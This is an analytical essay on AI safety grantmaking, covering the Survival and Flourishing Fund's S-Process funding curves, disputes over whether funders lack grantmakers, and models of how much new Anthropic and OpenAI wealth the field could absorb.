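The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was a recommender in the second half of 2021, when the fund gave away about $9.6 million. Each recommender described a group with three numbers: the value of its first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how much the curve bends between those two points.

Software then simulated the recommenders taking turns. At each turn, it gave $1,000 of one recommender's money to the organization where it was worth most, according to that recommender's curves. One option was an imaginary organization called "hold", which stood for keeping the money for a later round. Once the next $1,000 was worth more in "hold" than in any real organization, the recommender stopped giving, so "hold" acted as that recommender's funding bar.

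If the curve is a straight line, the group gets

**grant = L × (1 − b/v)**

where L is the most the group could use, v is the value of its first dollar and b is the bar. Suppose the first dollar is worth twice the bar. A group that could use $200,000 then gets $100,000, and a group that could use $400,000 gets $200,000.

| Value of the first dollar | Grant if the group could use $200,000 | Grant if it could use $400,000 |
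|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times the bar | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| 2 times the bar | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| 4 times the bar | $150,000 | $300,000 |
| 10 times the bar | $180,000 | $360,000 |

Once a group's first dollar is worth more than 1.5 times the bar, doubling L raises its grant by more than doubling v does. A superb group that could use $200,000 can therefore get less than a good one that could use $400,000. That is reasonable if the second group could in fact use twice as much. But recommenders usually know less about L than about the quality of a group's work, and they get much of their information about L from the applicant.

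Recommenders can bend the curve so that it stays high for most of its length and falls near the end. For example, if the loss of value grows with the cube of the grant, a group that could use $200,000 gets $159,000 instead of $100,000 at the same bar. But the group still gets less than the full $200,000 under any such curve, because the last dollar is worth nothing by definition.

This is awkward for a recommender who thinks a group has an excellent use for exactly $200,000 and no plans beyond that. Mowshowitz noticed an easy workaround. If the group gives some account of how it would use $400,000, even just that it wouldn't need to raise money next year, the recommender can enter the larger number and the group will probably get at least the $200,000 it needs. This doesn't require deceiving anyone, but a group that honestly reports no further plans gets less.

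### What a group gains by asking for more

Mowshowitz listed things that would help a group get funding, which he distinguished from what he wanted groups to do. Asking for a lot of money and having a credible case for being able to spend it were near the top. A smaller request is more likely to be funded in full, but recommenders also tend to anchor on the amount requested.

Suppose a group can productively use $200,000 but persuades a recommender that it can use $400,000, so its grant rises from $100,000 to $200,000. On the group's true curve, the value of each additional dollar falls from half the first dollar's value to zero over the second $100,000, so that money does half as much good as it would at the bar. The exaggeration costs the funder the equivalent of $50,000 in grants at the bar.

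A group that has said it can spend a large grant is also under pressure later to spend it, because funders may take unspent money as a sign that it needs no more. Some recommenders in 2021 told groups not to feel obliged to spend their grants soon, but Mowshowitz thought the problem remained. This pressure is particularly likely to harm a research group with too few supervisors.

He also thought that the 2021 round had too much money for the good options the recommenders knew about. Any one recommender, given the whole budget, would have returned a substantial part of it. Together they came close to spending it all, but only by combining the organizations each thought worthwhile. In those conditions, an organization mostly had to avoid giving anyone a reason to reject it, and being much better than the other acceptable organizations helped less than it should have.

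That judgement was about one round, five years ago. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, the round's total was near the middle of the range the fund had predicted. Every main round since the second half of 2022 has exceeded the top of its predicted range. The 2024 round distributed $19.86 million, when the fund had predicted $5–15 million. Recommenders have apparently found plenty they want to fund since 2021, though the totals could also have risen because Jaan Tallinn, the main funder, had more to give or accepted a lower bar.

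### How the process works now

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes the same basic method. Twelve recommenders drew curves showing the marginal value of funding each application, and revised the curves as they talked. Tallinn drew his own curves to show how much he would defer to each recommender, and he could adjust the final grants.

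In 2021 the developers planned to let recommenders enter any curve in which the value of additional money falls as funding rises. A recommender could then keep the value high up to $200,000 and drop it sharply afterwards, so the group would no longer need to explain how it would use the next $200,000. But curves that can only fall cannot represent a group whose second million is worth more than its first, as may have been true of the Against Malaria Foundation in 2013. Software that compares one $1,000 step at a time would also tend to miss such a group, because none of the early steps would look worthwhile.

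The S-Process generally favours groups that at least one recommender is excited about over groups that everyone mildly likes, according to a summary of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-process recommendations announcement*. In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety groups, received a recommendation of $1.6 million. Three recommenders in a track focused on freedom accounted for $1.56 million of it, and the six in the main track for $46,000. The main-track recommenders may still have liked the institute but recommended little because extra money looks less valuable once someone else has funded a group.

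This rule allows unusual projects to get funded, but it also lets overestimates lead to larger grants. Suppose a group could use $400,000, and six recommenders estimate that amount independently, with a standard deviation of $100,000. The highest estimate will average about $527,000. If the recommenders agree about everything else, the one with the highest estimate will keep giving after the others have stopped. If the bar for funding is half the value of the first dollar, the group will get about $263,000 instead of the $200,000 it would get under an accurate estimate. Discussion among the recommenders should remove some of these errors, unless the most optimistic one is also the most persuasive.

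The fund now allocates part of the money through a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated recommender whose curves are the average of all the recommenders' curves. It accounted for $3.6 million of the $34.3 million recommended in 2025. It supplied $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR.AI, which suggests that many recommenders thought moderately well of the group. Averaging reduces the effect of one person's enthusiasm, but it doesn't correct errors that all the recommenders share, such as believing the same ambitious hiring plan.

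About $9.7 million of the 2025 total was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too. The algorithm boosted applicants who accepted a pledge, because it counted the outside money the pledge was meant to attract. These pledges test whether a group can raise more money, but not whether the group can use it.

The same approach now underlies Lightcone Commons, the platform distributing much of the Long-Term Future Fund's remaining balance. Its makers, who also run the forum LessWrong, helped develop the tools behind more than $100 million of earlier grants. Each funder or evaluator sets the order in which projects receive money, funding one until another dollar would do as much good in the next. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (posting as thezvi) describes the platform as the S-Process opened to anyone giving away at least $100,000 this year.

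When several funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away in the round. If one is giving $3 million and another $1 million, the first pays $300,000 of a $400,000 project and the second pays $100,000. *Lightcone Commons* presents this as a remedy for funders' habit of waiting. Each would prefer to give last and save money for things that only they care about. A funder can still avoid paying by leaving a project off the list, but then the project may get too little money.

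Evaluators earn 2% of the money directed through them. This pays for good judgement, but it also means they earn more by finding uses for money than by advising a funder to keep it. The platform has decided its first round and plans one every three months. This could reduce exaggerated requests, because a group that can reapply in three months has less reason to ask for everything it might need over the next two years.

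*Lightcone Commons* acknowledges that a group's room for funding is often hard to judge. No algorithm removes that difficulty. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also changes its recommenders each round and warns applicants that new ones may have different opinions, so a group's estimated room can change considerably from one year to the next even if the group itself does not.

### Where another $15 million would have gone

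Once recommenders have drawn their curves, the Survival and Flourishing Fund can simulate how they would allocate a larger budget. The fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reports two such simulations, one with an extra $5 million and one with an extra $15 million. The fund published the results so that other donors could fill some of the gaps. The table shows five of the 55 entries. Palisade Research studies dangerous AI capabilities, the Tarbell Center supports journalism about AI, and SecureBio works on biological risks.

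| Group | Original recommendation | Extra from $5M more | Extra from $15M more |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | $548,000 | $220,000 | $1,210,000 |
| MATS | $289,000 | $90,000 | $220,000 |
| Palisade | $1,133,000 | $40,000 | $460,000 |
| Tarbell | $783,000 | $150,000 | $380,000 |
| SecureBio | $754,000 | $780,000 | $950,000 |

A single figure for each group would be less useful, as SecureBio and METR illustrate. SecureBio would get 16% of the first extra $5 million but less than 2% of the next $10 million. Its best unfunded work seems to have been just below the bar for funding, with much less work worth funding after that. METR would get 4% of the first $5 million and 10% of the next $10 million, so the recommenders apparently thought it could use much more money at a slightly lower standard. Part of the difference may be artificial, because the larger simulation used a cruder rule to divide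 its last $10 million among recommenders.

For a donor with $100,000 to give, the $5 million column is the most useful public guide because it is closest to the actual margin, but it can go out of date within weeks if another funder makes a large grant to one of these groups. GiveWell's levels have a similar weakness, but they at least include a probability that a charity will need each part of the money.

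The simulation shows where the recommenders thought the next dollars were best spent, given what they believed other funders would do. None of these figures is an upper limit on what an organization could use. The simulation divided only $15 million, so it could not show what METR would do with $20 million.

### Estimating what a fund can use

A fund that makes small grants also has room for more funding, but how much depends on the applications it receives. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, written for an EA Forum event about extra funding, starts from the work the Long-Term Future Fund was doing, including helping people change careers, supporting independent researchers and starting work in new areas such as information security. It estimates that this work costs well over $1 million a year and that $1 million pays for roughly ten person-years, at $100,000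 each.

The post calls that arguably the minimum viable scale. Donors can use a minimum to tell when a fund has too little money to do its job, but to judge whether the fourth million is worth as much as the first, they need to see the grants that the fourth million would pay for.

A fund can show donors what extra money would support by ranking its applications and describing a few just below its cutoff. Suppose it has $3 million and would next fund a six-month interpretability project for $60,000. A donor can judge that project directly, without relying on a curve of estimated returns or an average of past grants. But the fund chooses which examples to show, and one unusually good rejected application could make the next $1 million look more useful than it would be. A random sample of the next 20 applications would be more convincing than the three best ones.

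According to the post, other funders were unlikely to soon take over everything the Long-Term Future Fund did. The fund is now closing, and its successor's starting balance is around the bottom of the post's estimate, so the successor will have to either raise more money or do fewer of the things the fund did.

### The argument over grantmakers

Funders need staff with time to act on estimates of what a group can use, and in May Muehlhauser argued that a shortage of such staff was now the main obstacle. He wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, but that only a tiny number of people could find and assess the opportunities. He expected a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that person, he argued, the money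 would usually sit in an account for another year.

Scott Alexander found this hard to reconcile with the groups he knew. He thought Palisade, METR, MATS, Tarbell and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, could each absorb another $10 million. He offered the list as a quick proof of concept rather than a considered recommendation.

Alexander also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where he has sometimes been a recommender. The fund hires people for a month or two to direct millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. He argued that if this works, Coefficient should be able to do the same, and that if grantmaking is too hard for that, the fund may be doing harm and should stop.

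Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a group could have a funding gap even if Coefficient thought well of it. They have different remedies.

| Reason for the gap | Would more grantmakers at Coefficient help? | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| The group wants a wider range of funders | Not much | Gifts from other donors |
| Its extra uses fall below Coefficient's bar | No, unless they improve the plans | A donor with a lower bar |
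| It found new uses after its last grant, and Coefficient can't recheck every few months | Yes | Short updates between reviews |
| Its renewal is waiting for review | Yes | Faster reviews |

He added that some gaps might already be closed, because Coefficient had approved a large grant that Alexander hadn't heard about. Julia Wise, another commenter, noted that Coefficient had funded almost all of the five groups, most of them within the past year. Muehlhauser declined to discuss individual groups, so nobody outside Coefficient could tell which explanation applied to which group.

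The fund's 2025 simulation gives only limited support to Alexander's claim. With $15 million more, the recommenders would have given METR, MATS, Palisade and Tarbell about $2.3 million between them, or 15% of the money. They saw worthwhile uses beyond the original grants, but preferred to spend the other 85% elsewhere. The simulation couldn't test the claim itself, because giving each of these four groups $10 million would have cost $40 million.

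Muehlhauser answered that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders mostly respond to applications. Coefficient's new staff, at least on his team, would probably spend most of their time on strategy and on active grantmaking, which takes far longer. That answers Alexander's dilemma fairly well, since a method can suit one kind of grant and not another. But it means that hiring these staff would help METR's next renewal less than the phrase "bottlenecked on grantmakers" suggests.

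### Twenty-eight people per grantmaker

Marcus Abramovitch tried to check the claimed shortage of grantmakers with a rough count. He estimated that 1,400 people work on AI safety and divided that by about 50 full-time grantmakers, which gives 28 people per grantmaker. He thought an average organization has perhaps ten staff, so each grantmaker would be responsible for only about three organizations. Many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and need no grants, which makes the workload look even lighter.

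The figure of 50 grantmakers is uncertain too. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports an estimate of 30 to 60 from Julian Hazell, who used to work at Coefficient. That range gives 23 to 47 people per grantmaker, so it doesn't change Abramovitch's conclusion much.

A Coefficient grantmaker replied that the ratio should count people who could be working on AI safety if they had funding. The objection is fair, because a grantmaker who funds three of 100 proposals still has to read all 100, and creating a new organization can take much longer than renewing a grant to an existing one. Abramovitch answered that this number could include almost everyone, and that if money is plentiful and good projects are scarce, some grantmakers should leave to run projects themselves.

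Counting dollars makes the workload look heavier. The *AI safety funder bulletin*'s total of nearly $1.8 billion for 2026 comes to about $36 million for each of 50 grantmakers. If there had also been 50 in 2025, the figure for that year would have been $11 million each. Neither ratio measures how much work is waiting, because a $70 million renewal may take less time than 20 grants of $50,000 to people nobody at the funder has met.

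Teams have also grown. Zurek reports that Longview went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and that Coefficient's technical safety team tripled over the same period. Coefficient's funding for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding is on course to nearly triple this year. We would expect this if grantmakers' time limited giving, but a funder with more money would also hire more people and give more even if staff time had not been limiting its grants.

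Coefficient's commitments in August reached $352 million, and anyone hired from the May recruitment round would have had little time to contribute by then. The existing staff could evidently grant much more money than they had been granting. This weakens the claim that giving was close to its limit in May, unless many of the August grants came from work that was already well advanced.

### Fifteen hundred applicants

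Coefficient extended the deadline for its new roles because it had received too few applications. It eventually received more than 1,500, according to a rejection email that a pseudonymous commenter posted in June. The roles covered biosecurity and other catastrophic risks as well as AI, so not all of the applicants wanted to make AI grants, but the commenter took the total as a sign that the shortage of grantmakers was imaginary.

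Muehlhauser had already said that Coefficient often hires fewer people in a recruitment round than planned, because too few candidates meet its standard. He said it keeps that standard high partly because managers' time is scarce. Generalist posts often suit new graduates, he said, but Coefficient can hire only so many before it needs more experienced managers. Funders' growth is therefore limited in much the same way Penrose described for firms.

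A commenter replied that Coefficient should hire more managers. That may well be right, but its grantees are also trying to hire experienced managers who understand AI safety. If a good head of research leaves a nonprofit to become a grantmaker, the nonprofit may no longer be able to carry out its plans, even though the funder can review more proposals.

The loss from a missing grantmaker depends mostly on what happens to the grants they would have made. Suppose they would have granted $30 million, and that a year's delay reduces a grant's value by 10%. If all the money is delayed by a year, the loss is $3 million. If colleagues approve three-quarters of it on time, the loss is $750,000. That could still justify a good salary and a lot of a manager's time, but the case for hiring is much weaker than the $30 million figure suggests. Coefficient would have to compare the grants it delayed with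 those its remaining staff picked up to know which example is closer.

### Whether to investigate less

Another commenter, Buhl, asked why Coefficient didn't lower the standard of its investigations instead of hiring. Hazell replied in June that AI safety grantmakers were already investigating less rigorously than a year earlier, though he stressed that this was only his impression.

A simple example shows when quicker reviews help. A grantmaker has 1,600 hours a year to review 80 proposals of $1 million each. Good proposals do twice as much good as spending at the bar, and bad ones do none. A thorough review takes 80 hours and is always right, while a quick one takes 20 hours and is right 80% of the time. Unspent money does as much good as spending at the bar.

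If 48 of the 80 proposals are good, a funder doing thorough reviews can cover 20 and find about 12 good ones, a gain equivalent to $12 million of spending at the bar. With quick reviews, the funder can cover all 80 and approve about 38 good proposals and six bad ones, a gain of $32 million. Even funding all 80 without review would gain $16 million, more than the thorough reviews.

If only eight of the 80 proposals are good, thorough reviews become the better choice. A funder using them finds about two good proposals and gains $2 million, while a funder using quick reviews approves more bad proposals than good ones and loses $8 million. Quick reviews do better only if more than about 27% of the proposals are good.

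Thorough reviews can also be better when bad grants cause damage beyond the wasted money. With 48 good proposals, they are better if the additional damage from each bad grant would cancel out the good done by more than about $3.1 million in grants that just meet the funder's bar. A weak interpretability project is unlikely to be that harmful, but a grant that helps an AI company grow might be. One commenter cited Coefficient's early grant to OpenAI as a reason for caution.

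This suggests quicker reviews for renewals of groups with good records and more care with new projects that could backfire. According to its grantmaker, Coefficient already makes some renewals very quickly but spends longer on others because staff can help with hiring, strategy and new plans. Without evidence from grantees, it is hard to judge whether that help is worth the delay, and grantees have good reason not to criticize their largest funder.

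A funder can save only a limited amount this way. Another commenter pointed out that legal and administrative work rises roughly with the number of grants, whatever their size. Funders could also pay outside experts to review proposals part-time, as government science programmes do, but many of the best reviewers in AI safety work for potential grantees or their competitors.

### Telling a group's limit from its funder's

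A group that could use $20 million may receive only $8 million because it doesn't want any funder to supply more than half its budget. If other donors give it $4 million, it can accept only $4 million from Coefficient. Each extra dollar from another donor would let it accept one more from Coefficient, but an outsider could think $8 million is all it can use.

Coefficient may also be unwilling to fund a group that could use the money. Zurek reports that it doesn't fund some types of project because of constraints on its public position. A funder's future budget is also uncertain. The first question in Austin Chen's *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) is how likely leading AI companies are to lose around 80% of their value within two years, and how badly that would hurt safety funding. One person he consulted relayed an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher.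 A funder worried about such a crash might hesitate to pay for 50 new jobs that it could have to stop funding, even if the group is ready to fill them.

Public data can't currently distinguish between these explanations. Manifund's *Trace* collects AI safety grants from public sources, which helps show who funded whom. But a $3 million grant looks the same whether the group asked for $3 million or $10 million, and requests that nobody has read don't appear at all. Funders and groups could publish the following information, or at least share it with each other.

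| What to record | Sign that the group is the limit | Sign that the funder is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Amount requested and reason for giving less | The remaining plans fall below the bar | Nobody has assessed them |
| Time from request to decision | Short, with a small grant | Long, with most of it spent waiting |
| Posts in the hiring plan | Funded but empty | Strong candidates but no salaries |
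| Supervisors' time | Already full | Free for new staff |
| Results after an unexpected gift | Output barely rises | Output rises in line with spending |

No single row is enough to estimate how much funding an organization can use. A funded post can be empty because the salary is too low, and a long delay may reflect real doubt about the organization.

Reasons for partial funding would be the easiest to collect, since grantmakers already have them. In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, Larks suggested that Coefficient tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which of the four explanations applied to each applicant. A recommender could then fill a gap that existed only because Coefficient was busy, and think harder about one that Coefficient had left deliberately. Groups might object to funders sharing unfavourable judgements, since one reviewer's mistake could then lose them several grants.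 Funders could avoid most of that problem by sharing only that a renewal was still pending.

Measuring what groups do with extra money is harder, because funders give more to groups they already think will do well. The Survival and Flourishing Fund may be able to partly solve this problem, because in 2021 Tallinn chose its recommenders partly at random, and different recommenders would have produced different grants. If he still does this, the fund could work out which groups got more money because an enthusiastic recommender happened to be chosen, then compare their work two years later with that of similar groups that got less by chance.

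The fund's records would need to cover several rounds, since one round has too few groups for a reliable comparison. The grants are also small. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* counts 89 recipients that year, which puts the average at about $386,000. Funders could learn a lot from a good result about the next few hundred thousand dollars for a typical group, but very little about whether METR could use another $10 million.

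## What can be done with money organizations cannot yet use

Donors may soon have far more money for AI safety than existing groups can use well. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and its founders and many of its staff plan to give away much of their wealth. Nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI safety. Most of the large figures in the news are promises or projections, and they cover giving to all causes.

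### Pledges, projections and grants

The Anthropic amounts in the table use the offer price of $83 a share.

| Money | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic founders' pledges | $112bn | Not legally binding |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70bn | Shares set aside, no timetable for giving |
| Anthropic employees' pledges and the company's match | about $66bn | Outside estimate |
| All giving from AI wealth | $37–40bn a year | Projection |
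| OpenAI Foundation | $1bn | Pledge in March to grant it within a year |
| Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | over $1bn | Grants on track for 2026 |

Only the last row is limited to AI safety and consists of actual grants. The founders' pledges are the least certain. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's listing documents call them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and that the founders have not settled the amounts, timing or recipients. The founders may have to keep most of their shares until November 2027, though they could be free to sell or give away some in about May. Many employees also can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026).

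The Public Benefit Fund may do little for safety nonprofits. Olson reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026) that Anthropic expects to keep doing much of its own safety research in-house and wants the fund to make other kinds of giving possible, perhaps including help for workers affected by AI. The OpenAI Foundation's pledge also covers much more than AI safety (Beaty, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*, 2026).

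The projection of $37 billion a year comes from *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026), a widely read essay by Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe. She estimated AI companies would create about $370 billion of charitable assets and assumed donors would spend 10% of them each year. Coefficient's Alexander Berger used the same rate when he told Smith to expect roughly $40 billion.

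Giving away 10% a year would be unusually fast. The Stanford political theorist Rob Reich, in a July discussion with Berger published in Asterisk as *What should we do about all this AI money?*, said the wealthy usually give away 1–1.5% of their wealth a year. At that rate, $370 billion would produce $3.7–5.6 billion a year for all causes. Berger thought 10% was not a crazy assumption, because these donors may want to give sooner than earlier ones did. But he stressed that outcomes could vary very widely.

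### A model with a $20 billion backlog

Pierre Chuzeville's *AI safety philanthropic capital* (July 2026) models how much of this money could reach AI safety and how much the field could use responsibly. He presents the result as a scenario rather than a forecast. The table shows his base case.

| Year | Available for AI safety | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $0.41bn | – |
| 2028 | $6.84bn | $0.92bn |
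| 2033 | about $6.84bn | all of it, for the first time |
| 2035 | about $6.84bn | up to $14.86bn |

The model assumes that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders both gain access to their wealth in 2028, so the money arrives almost all at once. The amounts the field can't use each year from 2028 to 2032 add up to a backlog of about $20 billion.

If A is the money available each year, U is the amount the field can use in 2028 and g is the yearly growth in that amount, then

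**backlog = sum of A − U(1 + g)ᵗ for t = 0 to 4**

counting only the years in which some money goes unused. Chuzeville's totals fit a growth rate of about 59% a year. Changing one or two of the assumptions alters the result enormously:

| Assumption | Backlog by the end of 2032 |
|---|---|
| Chuzeville's base case | $20.0bn |
| Usable funding grows 28% a year | $26.2bn |
| Usable funding starts at $2.3bn in 2028 | $8.8bn |
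| Half as much money arrives | $5.6bn |
| Usable funding starts at $2.3bn and half as much money arrives | $1.1bn |

The 28% is the long-run growth rate of the hypothetical research group in the section on absorptive capacity. It is only an illustration, but it shows how much the backlog depends on whether the field can keep growing by more than half every year.

Halving the inflow is not an extreme change. In the base case, the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders together have about $300 billion and give 2.3% of it to AI safety every year, a larger share than Reich says wealthy people usually give to all causes combined. The founders give 4.7% of their $78.3 billion to AI safety, and the OpenAI Foundation gives 1.4% of its $221.5 billion. But the founders' pledges are now worth much more than $78.3 billion. If the $78.3 billion represents those pledges and the founders gave the same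 share of their current value, the yearly total would rise to about $8.4 billion.

The starting value of $2.3 billion comes from correcting the model's estimate of present spending. Chuzeville estimates the whole field's funding at $0.22 billion in 2025 and reaches $0.92 billion for 2028 by assuming growth of 61% a year. But the *AI safety funder bulletin* counted about $0.55 billion for 2025, which would grow to $2.3 billion by 2028 at the same rate.

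### Whether the field already uses more than that

The model's $0.41 billion for 2027 is far below the $1 billion or more that Coefficient expects to commit in 2026, but much of the difference comes from scope. Chuzeville's core result covers only the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders, so it leaves out Coefficient, every other existing funder and Anthropic's ordinary employees. He also defines AI safety strictly, which may exclude some of Coefficient's spending on security and fieldbuilding.

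Coefficient's figure also includes money for later years. If its grants last two and a half years on average, as the latest ones for Redwood and Epoch AI do, the $1 billion from 2026 pays for about $400 million of work a year. The $0.41 billion may therefore be a reasonable guess for two new sources, but it would be a bad estimate of the field's total funding in 2027.

The $0.92 billion that the field can supposedly use in 2028 is harder to defend. If Coefficient commits another $1 billion in each of 2027 and 2028, its overlapping grants alone will pay for about $1 billion of work in 2028. Either the field can use more than the model estimates, or Coefficient will fund a good deal of weak work. The commitments show only that Coefficient's staff expect the money to do enough good, so they can't settle which is true.

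Existing funders also take up capacity that the new donors would otherwise use. If the field could use $2.3 billion in 2028 and existing funders supplied $1 billion every year, the backlog would be $11.8 billion instead of $8.8 billion. A backlog of several billion dollars is therefore quite plausible, but only if the founders and the OpenAI Foundation give to AI safety at rates that few rich donors have reached.

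The backlog would also be temporary. In the model, the field could use $8 billion more in 2035 than donors offer that year. At that rate, it would clear $20 billion in two or three years. Donors need to decide what to do with the money before then.

### Holding the money

Much of the money will probably sit unspent by default, because newly rich employees are busy and financial advisers often steer them to *donor-advised funds*. These accounts give donors an immediate tax deduction and let them choose charities later, with no deadline. Reich called the funds a scandal for this reason. Berger replied that they pay out around 20% of their assets a year on average, several times the 5% that American law requires of private foundations. Reich accepted that industry reports give figures of 15–20% but pointed out that an average can conceal accounts that pay out nothing for decades.

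Deliberate waiting has a better justification. The group from the earlier example has five senior researchers, a $5 million budget and an output of 1. Spending a $10 million gift on top of that budget this year would raise its output by 0.5. If the group instead spends $5 million of the gift this year and $5 million next year, when it has seven senior researchers and an ordinary budget of $7 million, the first half adds 0.33 and the second adds 0.37. The same gift then adds 40% more output. Spending everything immediately is better only if a year's delay reduces the value of the second half by more than 55%.

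But if a second, identical group has had no extra money, the donor could give it the other $5 million this year, which adds 0.33 right away. Waiting to give the first group that money adds 0.37 a year later, which is better only if the delay reduces the value of the gift by less than about 10%. Holding money is therefore a good response to one group's limits, but a much weaker one if other good groups are short of funds.

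If AI progresses quickly, the delay could easily reduce the money's value by more than 10%. Coefficient Giving argues that money received today is worth more than money received in two years, because organizations need time to hire and plan. Its staff also think AI able to transform society may arrive within the next few years. A safety technique developed after companies have built such systems may be of little use.

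Small donors have a further reason to give soon. In December 2025, Jeff Kaufman, who directs a detection project at SecureBio, argued that if a lot of money will reach his favourite charities next year, his own dollars are worth more now (Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*). If Chuzeville's $6.84 billion a year came on top of the bulletin's $1.8 billion for 2026, with logarithmic returns and nothing else changed, a dollar in 2028 would do about a fifth as much good as a dollar in 2026. The drop would be smaller if there were more researchers or if less money came in.

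AI progress is also a reason to save. If agents learn to choose research problems and check their own work, a donor with cash will be able to buy a lot of research quickly, without waiting for anyone to train supervisors. Some people have wanted to keep most of the money for that final period. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, objected in 2023 that even a funder who knew when the final year would come would need people to fund, and that the field has to train those people beforehand. Better agents would weaken his objection, but a funder who relies on them is betting that they will be good enough at safety research before AI becomes dangerous.

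A donor who waits also has to decide how to invest the money. Anthropic's share price moved by more than $30 during its first three days of trading. If donors keep their reserves in AI shares, a crash will shrink those reserves just as other donors cut their giving. Chen, in his list of open questions, suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to AI. One person he consulted suggested that this may be fine, because money for AI safety might matter less after a crash. If so, AI shares would be worth most when donors most needed the money.

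That reasoning suits a reserve for the 2030s, but not money promised for salaries. A group that has hired 20 people on a three-year funding promise still has to pay them if Anthropic's shares fall by 80%. A donor who makes such a promise should sell enough shares to cover it.

Donors can hold the money themselves until a charity can use it. One donor, commenting on an EA Forum post, said he would be furious to learn that a charity was investing his gift for later, since he could have done that himself. The case is different when a group openly asks for several years of salaries, because the reserve helps it hire.

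### Training people and managers

If a shortage of trained people limits how much money the field can use, donors could pay to train more. This would reduce the backlog of unspent money, since training uses some of it now and lets organizations use more later.

Training uses little money, though. The stipends and compute for MATS's waiting list would cost about $43,000 per person. At that price, doubling the 2,000 to 2,500 technical fellowship places would cost around $86–108 million a year, less than 2% of the $5.9 billion that goes unused in 2028 in Chuzeville's model. Training mainly requires mentors' time, which is already scarce.

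Donors could do more by paying for whatever saves or adds senior staff time. They could fund research managers, a head of operations to take over a founder's administrative work, or a year away from a company job for an experienced engineer willing to supervise. Each expense is small but can raise the value of a much larger research budget.

The drawback of funding training is the delay. A junior researcher who starts in 2027 and needs three years of training can't supervise anyone until 2030. That training is nearly worthless to a funder who expects transformative AI in 2028, but one who expects it in 2040 should probably pay for as much training as mentors can provide. Funding management posts helps sooner, because a good operations hire can free a founder's time within months.

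GiveDirectly, for example, prepared in advance by spending months looking for whatever would stop it from growing quickly, according to the Associated Press. It sends cash by mobile phone, so one constraint was the supply of phones, which cost about $15 each. It raised investment to build a supply chain for many more. A safety group can look for its own bottleneck in the same way, but it can't fix a shortage of senior researchers by building a supply chain.

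### Founding new organizations

Hobbhahn argued for creating more organizations in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), written soon after he started one. He thought existing organizations were rejecting far too many capable people and could not grow fast enough to hire them. He guessed that the field had between two and 20 times as many suitable people as places, depending on how much training an employer would accept. He admitted that he had no solid method for this estimate and that he was biased.

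He also thought little would be lost if a new group failed. Many of its members would otherwise not work on AI safety, and if the group closed, they could take what they had learned to another one. He proposed a starter grant of $100,000–300,000 per person to let up to five people work together for a year. Even without a great agenda of their own, they could begin by repeating or extending other people's research.

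He responded to the objection that mentors were scarce by saying that every senior researcher was once junior and that some newcomers with management experience could supervise early on. Many capable mentors worked at AI companies, where they had little reason to take on beginners. More organizations would give people more places to learn to supervise.

Events have partly supported Hobbhahn. Apollo grew into one of the five groups that Scott Alexander thought could each absorb another $10 million. The field still turns away people its own mentors would accept, and funders now spend heavily on new groups, most of all Resolution. But employers still told MATS in late 2025 that they had too few supervisors. Hobbhahn had also stopped worrying about finding operations staff because many good candidates wanted to enter the field, but Zurek found experienced operations staff hard to recruit in 2026.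 New organizations have evidently not removed either shortage, though both might have been worse without them.

Hobbhahn called Redwood mostly a success because, even on a pessimistic reading, it had produced many talented researchers, but Shlegeris now regrets the hiring plan. The lesson for funders may be to finance more small trials, like Hobbhahn's five-person groups, and wait for evidence before paying for 50 staff. EA Funds takes roughly this approach with its new Transformative AI Fund, expecting most of the grants to achieve little or nothing and a few great successes to justify the rest.

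Small trials can't absorb the whole backlog. At $1.5 million per five-person group, spending $5.9 billion in a year would take more than 3,900 new groups with almost 20,000 staff, about 14 times Abramovitch's estimate of the number of people now working full-time on AI safety. Spending it through large grants would take 37 new grants the size of Resolution's every year. Donors could still get excellent value from another 50 small groups, which would cost only $75 million.

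### Recruiting founders

In *active grantmaking*, a funder's staff identify a gap, design a project to fill it and look for someone to lead it, rather than depending on whoever decides to apply. Coefficient Giving launched its largest attempt at this in September. According to its *Project Tailwind*, the programme combines a public call for founders with talent scouts, a bounty for successful referrals, direct outreach, and workshops and pitch days with other organizations.

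Funders can use this money to reach people who would never apply for a grant. Coefficient Giving thinks many potential founders now work at leading AI companies. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician and Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for him to start an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. If the institute brings in experienced mathematicians, it will add senior researchers to the field, which most grants to existing groups can't do quickly.

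Making grants quickly is risky because a superb mathematician can be a poor manager, and 12 days is little time to find that out. An initial grant of $10 million limits the damage better than a promise of $100 million would. Active grantmaking also takes a lot of grantmakers' time, which is already what Coefficient lacks most.

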